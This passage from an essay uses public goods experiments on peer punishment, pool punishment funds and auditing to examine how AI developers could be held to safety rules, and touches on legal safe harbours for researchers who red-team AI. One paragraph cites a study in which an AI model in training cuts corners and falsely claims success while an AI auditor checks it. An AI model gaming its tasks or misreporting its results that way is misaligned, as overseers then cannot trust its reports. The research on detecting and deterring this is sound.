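where $C$ is the net cost of contributing to the project, $b$ the benefit of being helped by one person, $c$ the cost of helping, $w$ the chance that another round follows, and $e$ the chance of failing to help by mistake. In one of their examples, a group of 100 plays 20 rounds on average, with $b=2$, $c=1$ and $e=0.05$. The left side is then about 17.9, while contributing costs 5. A free rider saves 5 and loses far more in help.

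AI developers need customers, insurers and prospective employees to help punish those that break the rules. A hospital choosing between two similar chatbots gives up very little by avoiding the one with the worse safety record, but it would give up more if that chatbot were otherwise better.

Shunning lets people punish rule-breakers at little loss to themselves, but it doesn't fund the audits needed to identify them, because the model assumes that everyone already knows everyone else's history. The condition also leaves out how much the project benefits the group. Shunning can therefore enforce a useless rule as firmly as a useful one, and customers could end up insisting on a meaningless certificate.

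Panchanathan and Boyd also found that a few Shunners could not take over a population in which people already helped one another regardless of who had contributed to the project. The Shunners refused to help people whom their neighbours considered in good standing, so the neighbours stopped helping the Shunners. Similarly, the first hospital to boycott a popular chatbot might just seem difficult to work with.

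*Human cooperation*, a published reply to the model, disputed whether it had solved the second-order problem, because the model left out people who accept help without giving any. Panchanathan and Boyd's rules do offer an answer, since anyone who refuses to help a person in good standing loses their own good standing. But others have to notice the refusal, so this again depends on good information.

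### When the punished hit back

The students in Zurich never learned who had punished them. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) kept the same basic game but told players who had punished them, and added a third stage in which they could buy punishment points against those people.

When Nikiforakis reshuffled groups each period and allowed retaliation, contributions in the last period averaged 3.1 tokens, compared with 9.3 in a control session without retaliation and 1.8 when nobody could punish. The averages over all ten periods are harder to interpret. Nikiforakis gives 3.77 with retaliation and 3.59 without any punishment, but his three equally large sessions with retaliation averaged 6.80, 2.47 and 5.83, which makes about 5.0 overall. That would be a 40% rise over the average without punishment, not so far below the 51% rise in his control session.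 The low last-period contributions are therefore better evidence than the overall average.

Players retaliated after only a quarter of the 136 punishments in these groups. About 55% of those retaliations matched the original number of points and 13% exceeded it. Retaliation evidently doesn't have to be frequent to discourage people from punishing. In the published version of the study, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), Nikiforakis concluded that contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

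Engelmann and Nikiforakis found that punishment raised earnings when players couldn't retaliate, but they found no such gain when players could. Their game lasted 30 periods, which might have given people time to settle their feuds, and allowed a wide range of punishments and reprisals.

Some people also punish those who have done nothing wrong. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten periods, and each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. Punishment counted as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. In some cities people punished these contributors as harshly as free riders.

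| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). Revenge seems to explain some of this punishment. Across all the cities, players who had received more punishment in one period punished contributors more in the next, even though they had to guess who had punished them. Some of the punishment that Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial may have been well meant, such as an attempt to get everyone to give more.

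Antisocial punishment was also stronger in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against cheating on taxes or fares. Data from sixteen groups of students can't establish why. Still, the result is a reason not to treat outside critics as a replacement for regulators, because private punishment worked best where people could rely on the courts and the police.

### Bans, lawsuits and lost access

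Outside researchers who audit AI at their own expense resemble the punishers in Zurich, though their motives are more mixed. A striking result can lead to publications for an academic or donations for a nonprofit. These rewards help explain why anyone does the work, but they favour work on famous products and surprising failures over routine checks.

Companies can retaliate much more cheaply than Nikiforakis's players could. Closing an account costs a company next to nothing and can end a researcher's project. In January 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills. Midjourney had banned Southen after he posted his first results, then banned the new accounts he opened to finish the work.

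Lawsuits are rarer and more frightening. In 2023, the social network X sued the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research into hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. Even a nonprofit that wins such a case can lose months of work to it. AI Forensics challenged the same company by counting the images Grok was making.

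Auditors who work inside a developer can lose their access. METR's researchers can know this without Anthropic threatening them, and an auditor might soften a finding without receiving a complaint.

Developers that criticise rivals have more money to defend themselves and a better reason to speak up, since they may win the rival's customers. That motive leads to some scrutiny but also makes it less believable. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, with each company's consent. Around the same time, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models for breaking the terms of service. Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety evaluations, but it still decided what counted as one.

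Careful developers may also attract something like antisocial punishment. A company that publishes its own models' failures gives critics more to quote than a secretive rival does. If critical coverage depends more on how much a company discloses than on how dangerous its models are, companies can best protect their reputations by disclosing less.

### A safe harbour for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers to make two such promises to researchers who test systems in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. The legal promise is not to sue them, and the technical one is not to suspend their accounts for this work. Researchers need both, because legal protection is of little use if they lose access to the system.

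Developers fairly object that a person who wants instructions for a weapon and a person checking whether the chatbot will provide them may type the same words. But if the developer alone decides who is acting in good faith, it can exclude its most effective critics. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, and that researchers should be able to appeal against a suspension. Someone would also have to pay for the vetting.

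American law only partly protects researchers who test AI systems. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law over good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it suits searches for security holes better than tests for bad medical advice. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for researchers who test AI for bias and other harms. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. These exemptions come up for review every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

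In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that would forbid it. The safe harbour covers only the company's own systems, and adoption is voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide can decline.

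A binding safe harbour would bring outside auditing closer to the original Zurich game, in which people could punish without fear of reprisal. Researchers would still have to fund their tests through an employer, a grant or a reward for each flaw they report.

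## When does a shared fund for punishment survive?

With pool punishment, no one has to confront a rule-breaker alone, but each member would still rather let the others pay. Whether the fund lasts depends mostly on how it treats people who obey the rule but don't pay the fee.

### The first punishment fund

Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 experiment in Japan put strangers into groups of four. In each round a player could give money to the group, and the experimenter doubled the gift and divided it among the other three. Some groups could also pay into a fund used to fine whoever had given the least to the group. The fine equalled the amount in the fund in a weaker version and twice that amount in a stronger one.

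Players paid into the fund, and contributions to the group rose, especially in the stronger version. People who had described themselves as distrustful gave less than others when there was no fund, but were more willing to support one. This makes sense if they held back because they expected others to cheat, rather than because they wanted to cheat themselves.

When Yamagishi repeated the experiment with 48 groups in North America, the main findings held. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and gave more when there was no punishment fund. Yamagishi had predicted that the two nationalities would differ in how much they paid for punishment, but they did not.

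The fund in these experiments never fined anyone for failing to support it. Purely selfish players would have left it empty, so its success is puzzling in the same way as the punishment in Zurich. The result also comes from a single session with a few rounds, so it doesn't show what happens once people notice that they earn more by skipping the fee.

### What happens when people copy the best earner

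Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, modelled that longer run. Their players don't plan ahead. They compare earnings, usually copy someone who is doing better, and occasionally try something else at random. In each round a few players, drawn from a larger population, have the chance to take part in a joint project, and each follows one of five strategies:

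- contributors pay into the project and punish nobody;
- defectors take part and pay nothing;
- non-participants stay out and earn a fixed amount elsewhere;
- pool punishers pay into the project and also, in advance, into a punishment fund;
- peer punishers pay into the project and afterwards fine each defector themselves.

A contribution costs $c$. The game multiplies it by $r$ and divides the result among the other participants. A pool punisher pays a further fee $G$, and the fund takes $B$ from each offender for every pool punisher in the group. If $n$ people take part, and $k$ of a player's companions contribute and $v$ of them support the fund, that player earns

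$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{as a pool punisher:}\quad & \frac{rck}{n-1}-c-G\\
\text{as a contributor:}\quad & \frac{rck}{n-1}-c-fBv\\
\text{as a defector:}\quad & \frac{rck}{n-1}-Bv
\end{aligned}
$$

where $f$ is 1 if the fund also fines contributors who skip its fee, and 0 if it leaves them alone. In their simulations, Sigmund and colleagues used groups of five with $c=1$, $r=3$ and $G=B=0.7$, and non-participants earned 1. The table gives one player's earnings when the other four all support the fund.

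| The fifth player's choice | Fund fines defectors only | Fund fines fee-skippers too |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute and pay the fee | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contribute but skip the fee | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Contribute nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stay out | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the fund fines only defectors, a contributor who skips the fee earns 2.0 instead of 1.3. Others copy this, the fund runs out of money, and defection spreads. If the fund also fines fee-skippers, contributing and paying the fee is the best choice. A fee-skipper then does even worse than a defector, because both pay the same fine but the fee-skipper has also contributed to the project.

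The option to stay out lets cooperation start again after it collapses. When defectors take over, everybody in the project earns nothing, so people leave for the fixed income of 1. Once nearly everyone has left, a few people who contribute can do better together than those outside. Defectors then return to exploit them and the cycle repeats, giving punishers another chance to establish themselves each time. When Sigmund and colleagues made participation compulsory, defectors took over permanently.

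In the limiting case where people always copy a better earner and rarely experiment, the long-run shares have exact values. A fund that spares fee-skippers has supporters only one seventh of the time. If it fines them, its supporters make up practically the whole population. Peer punishers, competing without any fund, have a share of

$$\frac{M+2}{M+8}$$

in a population of $M$ players, or about 94% when $M$ is 100. Fining people who fail to punish makes no difference to this result.

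Peer punishers last so well because they spend nothing on punishment once everyone contributes to the public good, so contributors who never punish can spread only by chance. A fund's supporters pay its fee every time, so contributors who skip the fee always earn more than they do unless the fund punishes them. When the two methods compete, peer punishers therefore win if the fund spares fee-skippers, and the fund wins if it punishes everyone who doesn't support it. The fund can identify non-supporters even when everyone contributes to the public good, because it has a list of who has paid, which peer punishers lack.

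The shared fund wins out, but everyone earns 1.3 under it, less than the 2 they would earn if they all contributed and nobody needed punishing.

### Five developers and a fee of 1

Suppose the five AI developers who each owe 10 in safety work agree to pay a fee of 1 each into a fund that penalises anyone who skips the work. If all of them do the work and pay the fee, each nets 19. A developer that does the work but skips the fee nets 20, so each has a reason to stop paying and the fund empties. One that skips both nets 24 if the other four carry on.

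A fine above 1 removes the incentive to skip the fee, and a fine above 5 removes the incentive to skip everything. With fines of 2 and 6, for example, the choices are as follows.

| One developer's choice, if the other four pay in full | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work and pays the fee | 19 | 19 |
| Does the work, skips the fee | 20 | 18 |
| Does neither | 24 | 18 |

Sigmund and colleagues leave out the developer that pays the fee but skips the work. It would net 23 without fines, and it may be the most likely offender in practice, since paid-up membership of a safety body looks good. The fund has to apply the larger fine to anyone who skips the work, whether or not they have paid the fee.

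The fund must also be able to afford its fines. If one developer skips everything, the other four have put in 4 between them. Suppose a fine costs as much to impose as it takes away, as in the game that Chen and colleagues analysed. The fund then can't pay for a fine of 6, and the offender can safely ignore the threat. If each unit spent from the fund instead takes away 3, the fund can impose fines of up to 12, which is enough to punish one offender. With two offenders, it holds only 3 and can impose fines of 9 when it needs 12, so a fund that can punish one offender may be unable to punish two.

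An empty fund is also stable, because if nobody else does the work or pays the fee, a developer that does both ends up at −5, while one that does neither stays at 0. Fines on developers that skip the fee can sustain a full fund without helping to start one.

When all five members behave, they still pay a total of 5 per round into the fund, even though there is nobody to fine. They are paying for stability, and they may reasonably start to resent the expense after a few years without violations.

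### Two experiments with real money

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested the model on 20 groups of five. After some practice games, each group played 25 rounds. Six groups could use only peer punishment, six only a fund, and eight could use both. Each round, a player could stay out and receive €0.40, or join and decide whether to contribute €0.50, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared among all who had joined. Supporting the fund cost €0.50 whether or not anyone broke the rule, and every offender lost €1 for each supporter. For the first ten rounds, only players who joined but did not contribute counted as offenders. From the eleventh round, players who did not support the fund also counted.

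In the groups that had only a fund, few players supported it during the first ten rounds. Support and contributions to the project both rose sharply once players who skipped the fee faced a fine. In the eight groups with both a fund and peer punishment, most players supported the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment fell almost to zero.

Introducing fines for people who skipped the punishment fee cut average earnings by about a third, to roughly €0.51 a round. If everyone contributed and paid the fee, each person could earn only €0.55, compared with €1.05 if everyone contributed and nobody paid for punishment. Traulsen and colleagues made the fund expensive on purpose, because with a cheap one they could not have tested whether people preferred the stable arrangement or the more profitable one.

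The fines for not paying the fee always came after ten rounds without such fines, so some of the change might be due to experience. The instructions also called the fund "police", which probably made paying seem more normal.

In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) avoided the problem of order by testing the two kinds of fund on different people. They divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 communities of 12 to 14, each of which played 50 rounds. Before every round, each student either stayed out or chose one of three versions of the game (without punishment, with peer punishment or with a fund). Students who chose the same version played together. In nine communities the fund fined only defectors, and in the other nine it also fined anyone who skipped the fund's fee. After each round the students saw what every strategy had earned, but not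 who had used it.

| | Fund fines defectors only | Fund fines fee-skippers too |
|---|---|---|
| Communities that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Communities that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Students choosing the fund, round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Students choosing the fund, round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Decisions to contribute to the joint project | 48.9% | 88.2% |

The students began with similar preferences, and most favoured peer punishment. Their preferences diverged as they learned how each fund worked in practice. Students who joined the fund's version of the game paid the fee in only 54 of 1,149 decisions when fee-skippers went unpunished, compared with 3,155 of 3,174 when fee-skippers faced fines.

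The fund was also less of a burden than the model implied. In the communities where it fined students who skipped its fee, students earned 4.46 units per round with the fund and 4.49 with peer punishment, including the 3 units everyone received to start with. If everyone had contributed, they would have earned 4.5 with the fund and 5 with peer punishment. Earnings under peer punishment fell half a unit short because some students still free rode and others paid to punish them. A fund costs money even when there is nobody to punish, but this put it at little disadvantage here because peer punishment seldom gets everyone to contribute.

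Both experiments helped peer punishment by not letting people retaliate, and helped the fund by not allowing it to be corrupt or incompetent. Zhang and colleagues describe both versions of punishment as idealised. Outside the experiments, either one could work better.

### When the money runs short

Traulsen's fund was unrealistically strong, because a single supporter could spend €0.50 to take €1 from each of four offenders. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, gave their fund a limited budget and asked whom it should punish first. Groups of four played 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens for the public good, which returned 1.6 for every token contributed, and another 9 tokens to keep or put into the fund. The fund took everything the worst offender had, then moved on to the next, until its money ran out.

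When each token in the fund removed one token from an offender, the fund worked better if it fined players who skipped its fee before it fined defectors. Players then supported the fund and contributed much more to the public good. Most people would probably put defectors first, since the fund exists to stop them, but that order used up the money before the fund could fine the fee-skippers. As a result, few players paid the fee, and the fund became too weak to deter defectors either. When each token removed three, the order no longer mattered because the fund had enough tokens to punish both groups.

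In another version of the game, the fund fined only players who didn't pay its fee. Players paid the fee but contributed little to the public good. An industry body could easily end up the same way, well funded because it strictly enforces membership dues, but lax about safety.

Fining fee-skippers first also left the fund with more unspent money, although the group as a whole earned no more. Ozono and colleagues point out that whoever runs such a fund might keep the surplus. That would give the people in charge their own reason to collect the fee, which would help the fund survive but might not benefit its members.

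Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, also tracked the fund's balance, using a computer model in which players on a grid interact only with their neighbours. Each supporter pays a fee of 1. Defectors owe a fine, and fee-skippers owe a fraction of it. In one set of simulations where that fraction was half, fee-skippers drove out the fund's supporters when the full fine was 1.99, but the supporters drove out the fee-skippers when it was 2.01.

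At a full fine of 2, fee-skippers owe exactly 1, the same as the fee they are avoiding. The five developers faced this threshold. Perc acknowledges that the break is so sudden because his model makes a simplification, which is that punishers punish unconditionally. He also acknowledges that supporters and fee-skippers can coexist in real life.

The fund could stay solvent with as many as half the players defecting, but never while fee-skippers survived, even though fee-skippers contribute to the public good. Defectors do badly when the fund is strong, whereas fee-skippers enjoy everything it achieves without paying for it, and so spread at the expense of the people who finance it. Even without fee-skippers, defectors can still drain the fund if fines are small and the public good returns little.

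Placing players on a grid does little to help a fund survive if those who skip the fee aren't fined. In a similar model, Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, found that peer punishers usually displaced the fund's supporters, who lasted only where peer punishment was weak. In some cases the two kinds of punisher undermined each other and defectors won. An industry with a weak inspectorate and a few critics might do worse than one with either alone, though a model of players imitating each other on a grid is weak evidence for that.

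### Starting with rewards

In *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) studied very large populations, where a few supporters can't start a punishment fund even if everyone is free to stay out. The supporters would pay the fee while almost everyone else didn't, and they would gain almost nothing from it.

Their solution starts with a reward fund that works like matched giving to charity. Some players put money in, an outside source adds to it, and everyone who contributes to the public good receives a share. Players who also support the punishment fund get a larger share.

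Players who pay for rewards then become more common first, because the matched money makes paying in worthwhile even though others also benefit. Supporters of the punishment fund do better still, since they collect the larger share without paying for the rewards. As they multiply, their fines reduce what defectors and fee-skippers earn. In the end everybody supports the punishment fund and nobody pays for rewards, which are no longer needed. Sasaki and colleagues compare this with subsidies for cleaner cars that expire once the market has changed.

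The punishment fund must still be used to fine anyone who skips the fee after the rewards have ended. Otherwise, the fund grows for a while and then collapses, and the cycle starts again. The plan also depends on an outsider to match the money. For AI developers, this might be a government or a large donor, who would need to commit for long enough to get the fund established.

Rule-breakers could set up reward funds too. *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2015) models defectors who reward one another on the same terms as contributors. When everyone mixed freely and the two sides started equal in number, defectors won unless the public good returned more to contributors than they put in. On a grid, where contributors could cluster, rewards helped cooperation even though defectors had them too. An early lead for contributors therefore seems to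 matter, so whoever hands out the first rewards should check who is getting them.

### Would people choose such an institution?

The models predict which arrangement lasts once people have it, but not whether anyone would vote for it or join it in the first place. People often dislike the idea of punishment until they have tried living without it.

In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, people in groups of 12 chose between two communities before each of 30 rounds. Members could punish or reward each other in one community but not in the other. Only about a third chose the community with sanctions at first. Its members soon contributed more and earned more, people moved across, and by the end the other community was practically deserted.

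Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). They reproduced the result in five laboratories and found the same tendency, but weaker, in the other two. The finding is about as well supported as any in this field. But individual members imposed the sanctions, so the experiment is evidence that people will move to a community with punishment, not that they will finance a fund. Participants could also see the other community's earnings and switch at no cost.

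It is harder to get people to join when those who stay out benefit anyway. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl studied this in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). In groups of four, each player first said whether they were willing to join an organisation that would make its members contribute in full. The willing players then voted on whether to create it at a shared cost, and a single vote against blocked it. The organisation had no power over players who stayed out.

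Suppose four of the five AI developers can set up a fund that costs 5 in total and binds only its members. Each member would net 12.75, compared with 0 if nobody does the work, and the fifth developer would net 24. With three members, each would still gain 6.33, but with only two, each would lose 0.5. A developer that cared only about its own profit should therefore accept a fund with three or four members. However, players in the experiment often voted such funds down and held out for one that included everybody.

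The players' refusal to go ahead without everyone hurt them in the short run, but it may have been sensible, because a player who expects the others to go ahead anyway has a strong reason to stay out. Companies may be more willing to proceed without everyone. Six signed the White House accord without Microsoft and Amazon, although joining an accord without fines is a much smaller commitment than joining a fund would be.

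James Andreoni and Laura Gee tried to make enforcement cheaper in *Gun for Hire* (2012). Their players could pay for an enforcer who punished only the lowest contributor, by just enough that this person would have preferred to be second lowest. Each player then tries to give more than somebody else, so contributions rise until everyone gives the full amount and the enforcer has no one to punish.

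Groups hired the enforcer more than 70% of the time, and it raised their earnings by 15% to 40%. Most of the gain came from a fall in private punishment, because people stopped spending their own money on it when they knew the enforcer would deal with the worst offender. The rule needs a reliable ranking of who contributed least. Contributions are easy to rank when they are tokens but much harder to rank when they are safety work, because two developers may have neglected different things.

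People also vote on such schemes with an eye to the price. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2011), in *State or Nature?*, let groups choose between peer punishment and a formal scheme whose fines they set themselves. For selfish players the condition for a useful scheme is simple. If each unit contributed returns $m$ to the person who paid it, the fine on each unit withheld must exceed $1-m$. And if there are $n$ players with $E$ each to contribute, the scheme is worth having as long as its cost per person, $f$, satisfies

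$$f < (mn-1)E.$$

For the five developers, $m$ is 0.6, $n$ is 5 and $E$ is 10, so the scheme would be worth having if it cost each of them less than 20, and they should readily accept a fee of 1.

Most groups in the experiment chose sensible fines, and formal schemes were popular when they were free. But when a scheme cost as little as a quarter of its potential gain, equivalent to a fee of 5 for each developer, most players voted for peer punishment. This was a reasonable choice, because peer punishment worked better than theory predicts, particularly when the group had voted for it.

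In *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (2014), Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran had groups of five vote several times over 24 rounds on whether to use formal or informal sanctions. Support for formal sanctions depended on their cost, and players often chose informal ones and used them successfully. When formal fines were too small to deter a selfish player, people contributed more if they had chosen the fines than if the experimenters had imposed them.

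Once a group in these voting experiments had adopted a formal scheme, every member paid for it automatically, so nobody could vote in favour and then skip the fee. Under the formula, the fine for the five developers therefore needs to exceed only 4, rather than 5 as before, since a developer that skips the work must still pay the fee. The experimenters had removed second-order free riding by collecting the money themselves. A government can do something similar through taxes or a levy, whereas a voluntary industry fund has to persuade its members to pay each time.

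### From students to companies

Zhang and colleagues gave all their players equal resources and kept them anonymous. The leading AI developers are few and know who the others are, and some are much richer than the rest. Their small number helps because nobody can hide an unpaid fee. But when one of five members leaves, the fund loses a fifth of its money, and a large member can threaten to leave to get the rules changed.

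The students had 15 seconds to choose between rounds, and more than three quarters of them mostly copied or stuck with whatever was earning the most. A company might decide on membership once every several years, after taking legal advice, and has only a handful of others to learn from. So we can infer very little about AI developers from the prediction that imitation will eventually favour a fund. The arithmetic of fees and fines is more relevant to them, since it applies to anyone who prefers more money to less.

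Inequality between developers changes the fine needed to deter them. A developer large enough to capture half the value of everyone's safety work would do its own share without any threat. If the other four split the rest equally, each gets back only 3.75 of the 10 it spends. A small developer therefore saves 6.25 by skipping the work, or 7.25 if it also skips the fee, so it takes a bigger fine to deter the companies that can least afford one. Charging smaller developers a proportionally smaller fee would reduce that saving only slightly, because most of it comes from skipping the work.

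Staying out also means something different in an industry. In the model, people who stay out get nothing from the project. A developer that declines to join a safety fund still benefits from the members' efforts, so in the model's terms it is a defector. To stay out in the model's sense, it would more or less have to stop competing in advanced AI altogether. Zhang and colleagues think the trade-off between efficiency and stability could well survive in games where nobody can stay out, but in the original model cooperation started because people could.

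Experimenters could also take a fine directly from a player's earnings. A private fund can't do this to a company that never agreed to be fined, and may have to sue to collect even from one that did. It can expel a member that doesn't pay, but expulsion only hurts the company if customers, insurers or governments care about membership.

People harmed by AI systems, such as patients who get bad advice from a chatbot, have no vote in an industry fund. Suppose a precaution costs each developer 10 and brings the industry only 5 in return, but saves patients 100. The five developers would be better off without a rule requiring it, so a fund they control would probably never adopt one.

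A shared punishment fund could also enforce rules that make outsiders worse off. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishment can sustain behavior other than cooperation. A fund that can fine developers for skipping safety tests can also fine them for publishing the results.

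## What changes when violations must first be found?

Players in most of the experiments so far could see for free what everyone else had contributed. Someone has to inspect AI developers to find violations, and inspectors can miss a violation or blame a company that did nothing wrong.

### How often to look

A developer that cares only about money will obey a rule if the fine it can expect for breaking it is larger than the gain:

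$$a\,d\,F > G$$

Here $a$ is the chance of an audit, $d$ the chance that the audit detects the violation, $F$ the fine and $G$ the gain from violating. Each of the five developers gained 4 by skipping its safety work. If the fine is 20 and audits detect every violation, they must reach one developer in five, or very slightly more, to deter violations. If they detect only half of all violations, they must reach two in five. If they detect fewer than one violation in five, even auditing every developer every time isn't enough, because a violator would expect to pay less than 4 in fines.

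If a regulator saved money by auditing only one developer in a hundred, the formula would require a fine a little above 400. None of the five ever nets more than 24, so nobody could collect that fine. People also seem to care more about the chance of punishment than the formula implies. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, ran an experiment in which players could take money from others and a third party could punish them. The chance of punishment strongly influenced would-be takers, but the size of the penalty did not. Sousa (2010) found that punishment could not promote cooperation in a public goods game when enforcement was unlikely. A company with lawyers might take a huge fine more seriously than these players did, but I wouldn't want a regulator to rely on that.

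Audits also rarely examine everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and spots 80% of the faults in those 8. A given fault has a 32% chance of coming to light in one audit, and over three annual audits the chance is

$$1-\left(1-0.8\times\tfrac{8}{20}\right)^3 \approx 0.69.$$

The conclusion there is that better detection and targeting matter more than extra auditors. The example doesn't fully support this. Perfect detection would raise the 32% only to 40%, while checking 16 controls would raise it to 64%. The advice assumes that software can improve detection at almost no cost, and it makes sense where that is true, but much of the work in an AI audit still requires skilled people.

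### Why auditors stop looking

The condition treats the chance of an audit as fixed, but auditors respond to incentives too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between a "solver" that may cut corners and an auditor that decides whether to check. Both are AI models in training, but the reasoning comes from the economics of crime and applies equally well to companies.

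Suppose an auditor earns 10 for each violation it catches and spends 2 on each audit, and that audits never miss. (Agarwal and colleagues also include a cost for false alarms, which this example omits.) Auditing pays only if more than one developer in five is breaking the rule. If fewer are, the auditor stops auditing, and developers notice and start breaking the rule. The two sides are in balance when one developer in five breaks the rule and the auditor audits one in five.

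Doubling the fine to 40 then halves the auditor's work, but one developer in five still breaks the rule. Audits need to reach only one developer in ten to deter violations, and if violations became any rarer, the auditor would have no reason to look. Doubling the reward for finding a violation does reduce violations, because auditing is then worthwhile even when only one developer in ten breaks the rule. But no reward of this kind gets violations down to zero.

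Agarwal and colleagues also show that behaviour won't necessarily settle at the balance point. Their remedy is to keep changing the rewards during training, which cut a small coding model's false claims of success by as much as 52%.

A funder could try the same with human auditors, but a training run gives feedback continuously, while an audit budget may change only once a year.

Even an inspector that never loses interest can lose its power to deter. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is capable or chronically short of capacity. Each period without an audit makes a shortage look more likely. Suppose a capable inspector at full effort audits the firm in half of all years, a constrained one does so in a tenth, and the firm initially thinks the two equally likely. The firm then puts the chance of an audit at 30%.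 After one year without an audit, its estimate falls to 24%, and after two it falls to 19%, which is too low for a fine of 20 to outweigh a gain of 4 from violating. The firm starts violating even though the inspector may be trying as hard as it can. Lukyanov cautions that a patient firm with a lot to lose might need a very long period without audits before it took the risk.

A clean audit interrupts the decline in deterrence because it proves that the inspector can still do the job. Other developers can learn that only if somebody announces the audit, which is a reason to publish the dates of audits that found nothing. Lukyanov also compares inspectors with the same average audit rate at the outset, and finds that deterrence holds up better through a silence when the constrained type is less constrained. For a body that audits AI, this favours a steady budget over one that rises and falls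 with a donor's finances.

Two further models differ in who does the checking. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) is about companies that must delete people's data from a trained model. Their auditor values both compliance and a surplus for future budgets. If that surplus comes from fines, an auditor that deters every violation reduces its own income. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users monitor the system themselves, and trusting it means checking it less often. When checking is burdensome, companies can shift more and more risk onto their users.

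### Punishing on weak evidence

Bad information does more damage than one might expect, because people keep punishing even when they know it is unreliable. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), put 192 people in Bonn, mostly students, into groups of four for ten periods. Before deciding whom to punish, each player saw a figure for every other member's contribution. The figure was always right in some groups, right 90% of the time in others, and right half the time in the rest. When it was wrong, it was a random number. The players knew how reliable their figures were.

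Players in Grechenig and colleagues' experiment used 12.8% of their opportunities to punish when the figures were accurate and 25.2% when half were wrong. Individual punishments were a little milder, but total punishment rose by about two thirds. The researchers had expected people to punish less when they might punish the wrong person.

| Accuracy of the figures | Punishment possible | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of possible gains achieved, periods 6–10 |
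|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 69% |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 44% |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 8% |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | 37% |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 34% |

When half the figures were wrong, players earned 31.2 per period if they could punish and 35.3 if they couldn't. Low contributors gave more after being punished, as in Zurich, but people who had given at least the average gave less. At 90% accuracy, contributions hardly fell, but groups spent so much on punishment that they did not earn statistically significantly more than groups that couldn't punish.

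Ten periods might be too few for people to learn restraint. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) had 339 students in Sydney play 50 rounds in groups of three. Each player contributed either everything or nothing, and the public record wrongly showed 10% of contributions as nothing but never showed a contribution that hadn't been made. The table shows average net earnings per round.

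| | Accurate record | 10% of contributions misrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Each token spent removes 3 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Each token spent removes 6 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

Ordinary punishment lowered earnings from 22.02 to 19.10 when the record contained errors, and the losses didn't fade with time. The drop is significant in the regression but not in a simpler test on group averages. Doubling the force of punishment raised contributions to 16 tokens out of 20, but the cost of punishing left earnings at about the level of groups without punishment.

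Wrongful fines also weaken the inspection condition. If an audit wrongly condemns a careful developer with probability $e$, obeying the rule no longer guarantees safety, and deterrence requires

$$a\,(d-e)\,F > G.$$

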